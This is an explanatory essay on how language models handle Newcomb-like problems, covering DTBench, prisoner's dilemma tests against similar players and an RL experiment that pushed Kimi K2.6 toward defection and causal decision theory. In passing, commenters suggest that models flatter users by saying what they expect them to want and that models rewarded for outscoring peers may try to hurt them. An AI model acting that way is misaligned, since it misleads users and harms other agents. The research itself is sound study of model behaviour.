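Psychologists have a principle that bears on these figures. It holds that the better people understand a correct principle of reasoning, the more they tend to follow it. Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, took it from work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky and tested it with several standard reasoning tasks. They ran experiments and also examined whether more reflective and more able people followed the principles more often.

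If this holds for Newcomb's problem, the answer that people move towards as they understand more is probably correct, so the survey would favour two-boxing. But people who already find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to become decision theorists, and their teachers may have influenced them. The forum post draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures and calls the specialists "astonishingly wrong". It tentatively suggests that people in some fields take one box more often because they have had less exposure to the culture of analytic philosophy.

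If more able people tended to favor one answer, the reason would be similarly unclear. They might see which answer is right, or they might just be more familiar with the arguments that their community prefers.

### DTBench

More capable language models tend to favour CDT less. Much of the evidence comes from DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, says that Caspar Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of the questions.

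DTBench has 407 capability questions with objectively correct answers. For instance, CDT recommends defecting in the twin prisoner's dilemma, whether or not CDT is the right theory. Random guessing scores 40%. A second expert checked every answer, so the benchmark's creators think a perfect reasoner would score close to 100%. The other 130 questions test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends one-boxing, and have no official right answer. Researchers can classify each reply as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither.

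The two parts correspond to a distinction the parallel thesis depends on, between knowing what a rule recommends and favouring it. A model could know exactly what each rule recommends and still favour any of them, just as Bostrom's sand counter could understand human morality perfectly and keep counting sand.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, quote a finding from Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models had more favourable attitudes towards EDT. They credit Oesterheld and his co-authors, who introduced the DTBench questions in 2024, with being the first to establish this trend.

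"Favourable to EDT" may be misleading, because DTBench doesn't score FDT separately. FDT and EDT agree on most problems involving predictors or copies, so a model that favours FDT will often give the answer that DTBench counts as EDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports a 2026 experiment in which researchers asked models directly which decision theory is correct. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100.

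### Why the trend may come from shared text

The trend would be stronger evidence if each model had worked out its view independently. But Kundu and colleagues note that developers train their models on overlapping data and that models from different companies behave alike in many respects. If ten models have learned from the same essays on Newcomb's problem, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who have never read about it.

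Shared text could also explain why more capable models lean further towards EDT or FDT. A more capable model may be able to reproduce more of what people have written, and much of the detailed writing about copies and predictors comes from LessWrong. In a 2013 survey mentioned in a DTBench question, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing among LessWrong users. Philosophers who specialise in decision theory prefer two-boxing, so a model's answer could depend on which community wrote more of the text or made its arguments easier to reproduce.

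One commenter on the Kimi experiment suggests another explanation, that models say what they expect the user to want to hear. FDT is obscure, and people who ask about it usually like it, which a more capable model would be better at guessing. The commenter also doubts that a model has a single preference, since it can play many characters, some of whom would favour CDT.

### How models treat players like themselves

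Kundu and colleagues tested choices as well as attitudes. They gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They sampled each decision ten times.

When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model but the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models began to cooperate as the similarity score rose, and did so every time once it reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, even 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of cases at a score of 80%, but less often at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

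These differences seem to reflect decision rules more than goals. Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the reasons in each chain of reasoning. All the models gave weight to their own payoff, and few mentioned the other player's welfare. At high scores, up to 96% of the chains included the argument that similar reasoners will make the same choice. The models that kept defecting tended to treat the other player as separate and beyond their control. So two models can both pursue their own payoff and still choose differently when they face a copy, which is consistent with the parallel thesis.

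The models also had to interpret the similarity score. In the twin prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent could read a score of x as the probability that the other player makes the same choice, and assume that the other player otherwise makes the opposite choice. Under EDT, cooperating is then worth 3x and defecting 5 − 4x, so cooperating is better when x is above 71%. Models more often assumed that a player that didn't match them would defect. On that assumption, cooperating is still worth 3x but defecting is worth only 1, so the threshold falls to 33%. Two EDT agents could therefore choose differently at a score of 50% because their world models differ.

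Some of the behaviour doesn't fit any careful rule. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. Three models cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable, and some cooperated much less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. It may be wrong to attribute a fixed decision rule to these models, since small changes in wording can alter what they do.

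### Why training can favour defection

Armstrong's other argument is about reinforcement. A trainer who rewards a system for counting sand should get a system that counts more sand. Training a system in the twin prisoner's dilemma, however, can lower the reward it gets.

Suppose a trainer samples many answers from one model and gives each answer its average payoff against the others. If a share c of the answers cooperates, the averages in a large group are:

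Cooperating answers: 3c

Defecting answers: 5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c

Defecting answers score 1 + c more than cooperating ones, whatever the others do. A CDT agent calculates the same gap, but with its probability that the twin cooperates in place of c. The trainer then makes answers more likely if they score above the group's average and less likely if they score below it.

| Share of answers that cooperate | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average | Group's average |
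|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |

When 90% of the answers in a group cooperate, the few that defect score 1.71 above the average, and those that cooperate score 0.19 below it. The next version of the model therefore defects more often. As this continues, the group's average score falls from nearly 3 to nearly 1. If every answer in a group is the same, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

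One reader of the Kimi experiment asked whether subtracting the group's average score was to blame, since it makes a group that always cooperates look no better than one that always defects. The experimenters answered that defecting answers would still get higher scores without the subtraction, so training would move in the same direction on average, but with more noise.

Another commenter thought the fall in reward showed that the training algorithm was badly broken, because the model had learned to choose the wrong action. The experimenters replied that the trained model would do better than the original against the same opponent. In the example, against an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time, a model that always defects earns 4.6 and the original earns 2.89. The training measures what each answer gains while the other answers stay fixed. It never makes a comparison between a model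 whose copies all cooperate and one whose copies all defect.

### The Kimi experiment

The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in this way. Most of their problems used smaller payoffs. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Some versions raised the lone defector's payoff to 10.

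They wrote 32 prompts. In one, the model runs one of two stalls at a fair, another instance of the same model runs the other, and each chooses whether to hold or cut its prices. No prompt contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the problem. At each of 70 steps, the model gave 16 answers to every prompt, or about 36,000 answers in all. According to a commenter, the average reward fell from 0.95 at the start to 0.001 at the end.

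Bell and colleagues had already explained why a learner might come to defect. The experiment tested whether training on these choices would also change Kimi's answers about decision theory in general, and it did. Across 1,000 samples, Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT.

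Only three of those 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Of the rest, seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three involved a stag hunt (a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do), and three were abstract.

But the effect depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi never answered yes in 20 attempts before training and answered yes in 18 of 20 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same problem, it never answered yes, before or after training. On the question about the survey of LessWrong users, the share of answers favouring CDT rose from about 12% to 25%, but most still favoured EDT.

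Training changed which decision rule Kimi favoured but hardly changed its ability to reason about decision theory. After training, it answered just under 90% of DTBench's capability questions correctly. The experimenters reported a slight drop that was hard to distinguish from noise. The parallel thesis predicts this result for a modest change at this level of ability.

### A new rule or a new goal

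Kimi's defection doesn't show that it now follows CDT, because an EDT agent may also defect against a copy. A language model chooses partly at random, so two copies can give different answers. Suppose an agent thinks that its own probability of cooperating is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. If it cooperates, it raises its estimate that its copy will cooperate from one half to two thirds. If it defects, it lowers the estimate to one third. With the original payoffs, EDT values the two acts as follows:

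Cooperate: 3 × 2/3 = 2

Defect: 1 + 4 × 1/3 ≈ 2.33

This EDT agent defects. If it were sure that it either always cooperates or always defects, it would compare a payoff of 3 with a payoff of 1 and cooperate. If it already knew its exact probability of cooperating, it would learn nothing new about the copy from its choice, and it would defect like a CDT agent. The experimenters make the same point with their own payoffs.

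A change of goal could also explain the defection. One commenter said that models rewarded for doing better than their peers will defect against them, and may even try to hurt them. A model whose goal had become to score more points than its copies would defect whichever of these rules it used. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises here too, since we may not be able to tell from behaviour alone whether a planner or its reward function has changed.

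The seven predictor questions count against this explanation. Newcomb's problem has no rival player, so a desire to outdo copies gives no reason to take both boxes, whereas a shift towards CDT does. But the training may have changed which theory Kimi associates with its own behaviour rather than how it makes decisions. One commenter noted that written discussions often link CDT with defecting, so a model trained to defect could start to endorse CDT just because the two appear together in text.

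### What learning programs can settle on

Bell and colleagues study programs that choose acts by their estimated rewards, a different kind of learner from Kimi. They prove that if such a program settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every act the program takes has the highest expected reward, given that it follows that policy.

Always cooperating with a twin is not ratifiable, because the twin cooperates too and a single defection would earn 5 instead of 3. Always defecting is ratifiable, because a single act of cooperation would earn 0 instead of 1.

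The table compares ratifiable policies with the best ones. In the coordination game, an agent and its twin get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted which of two cities an agent will go to and waits there. The agent gets 10 if it picks the other city and 0 if it meets Death. For Newcomb's problem, the table uses Bell and colleagues' prizes of 10 and 5.

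| Problem | Best policy and its average | Ratifiable policies and their averages |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always take one box: 10 | Always take both: 5 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Always cooperate: 3 | Always defect: 1 |
| Coordination game | Always A: 2 | Always A: 2; always B: 1; A a third of the time: 0.67 |
| Death in Damascus | Choose evenly at random: 5 | Choose evenly at random: 5 |

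So learning sometimes does as well as the best policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is the best one. In the coordination game, a program could settle on either A or B, and early luck might determine which.

A program may also never settle on a policy. One common type chooses the act with the highest estimate nearly all the time and tries the others occasionally. The only ratifiable policy in Death in Damascus is to choose evenly between two cities, so this type can't settle on it. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem in which programs that can choose evenly keep moving away from the only ratifiable policy. They prove that, under certain conditions, these programs almost surely never settle.

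The result also requires the program to keep experimenting. If it stops testing the choice to take both boxes, its estimate of that choice's payoff can stay too low, and the theorem no longer rules out that it will take one box forever. It would then earn more because it had failed to learn that taking both boxes pays 5 more at any fixed prediction.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the method used on Kimi, which adjusts the model's probabilities without estimating the value of each act. But one commenter showed that the same problem arises there too. Suppose the reward in a version of Newcomb's problem is 10p − x, where p is the model's probability of taking one box, and x is 1 if it takes one box this time and 0 if it takes both. All the answers in a group come from the same model, so they share one p. The two-boxing answers therefore score 1 more, so training lowers p, even though a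 model with a high p earns far more.

### Rewarding whole policies or teams

A different training method could favour cooperation. A commenter suggested creating many models with slightly different internal settings, having each play against its own copies, and keeping the models that score best. With the original payoffs, a model that always cooperates would earn 3 and one that always defects would earn 1, so the cooperators would be kept. This method compares whole policies, as a UDT agent does, while the Kimi experiment compared single answers from one policy.

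Companies could also reward a team of copies for its total payoff, which is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating answers would then average 5 + c and defecting answers 2 + 3c, so cooperation would always score higher. But this would change the goal, and a CDT agent that wants the highest total also cooperates, because cooperating raises the total whatever its twin does.

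Commenters disagreed about how training a model to cooperate would affect its views on decision theory. One thought companies have commercial reasons to make their systems coordinate, but that these reasons are consistent with Son-of-CDT. Another expected the training to move models towards EDT, FDT or UDT, since those are the main theories in their training text that support cooperating with a copy.

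Armstrong's reinforcement argument therefore carries over in one respect. A trainer can push the same model towards different decision rules, much as towards different goals, by changing how answers are scored. But rewarding a model for counting sand should lead it to count more sand, while rewarding each answer for its own payoff in a twin prisoner's dilemma leads to lower payoffs. A trainer who considered only how the algorithm improves each answer could unintentionally instil a rule that earns less.

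### From current models to more capable ones

The strongest models seem to lean away from CDT, even though Bell and colleagues' results might lead one to expect models to grow more sympathetic to it as companies do more reinforcement learning. One of DTBench's developers takes this as a sign that companies haven't yet done much of the kind of multi-agent training that would increase sympathy for CDT. Another possible explanation is that models' answers to questions about decision theory don't match how they act.

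The Kimi experimenters chose a very simple setting that would show the effect with few resources, and they think companies are very unlikely to train models on exact twin prisoner's dilemmas. They say that more realistic training might involve similar pressures on a much larger scale, but that those pressures could be weaker and noisier, and that further training could easily remove the effect.

We can't infer from the trend across models or the Kimi experiment which rule a far more capable agent would use. The trend covers models that learned decision theory largely from human writing, and an agent that could go well beyond that writing might reach conclusions nobody has published. It might also understand what its training was rewarding and choose a different rule for the future, as a CDT agent can when it rewrites itself. If it kept the rule its training gave it, it might have examined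 the rule and still accepted it, or it might never have had a reason to examine it.
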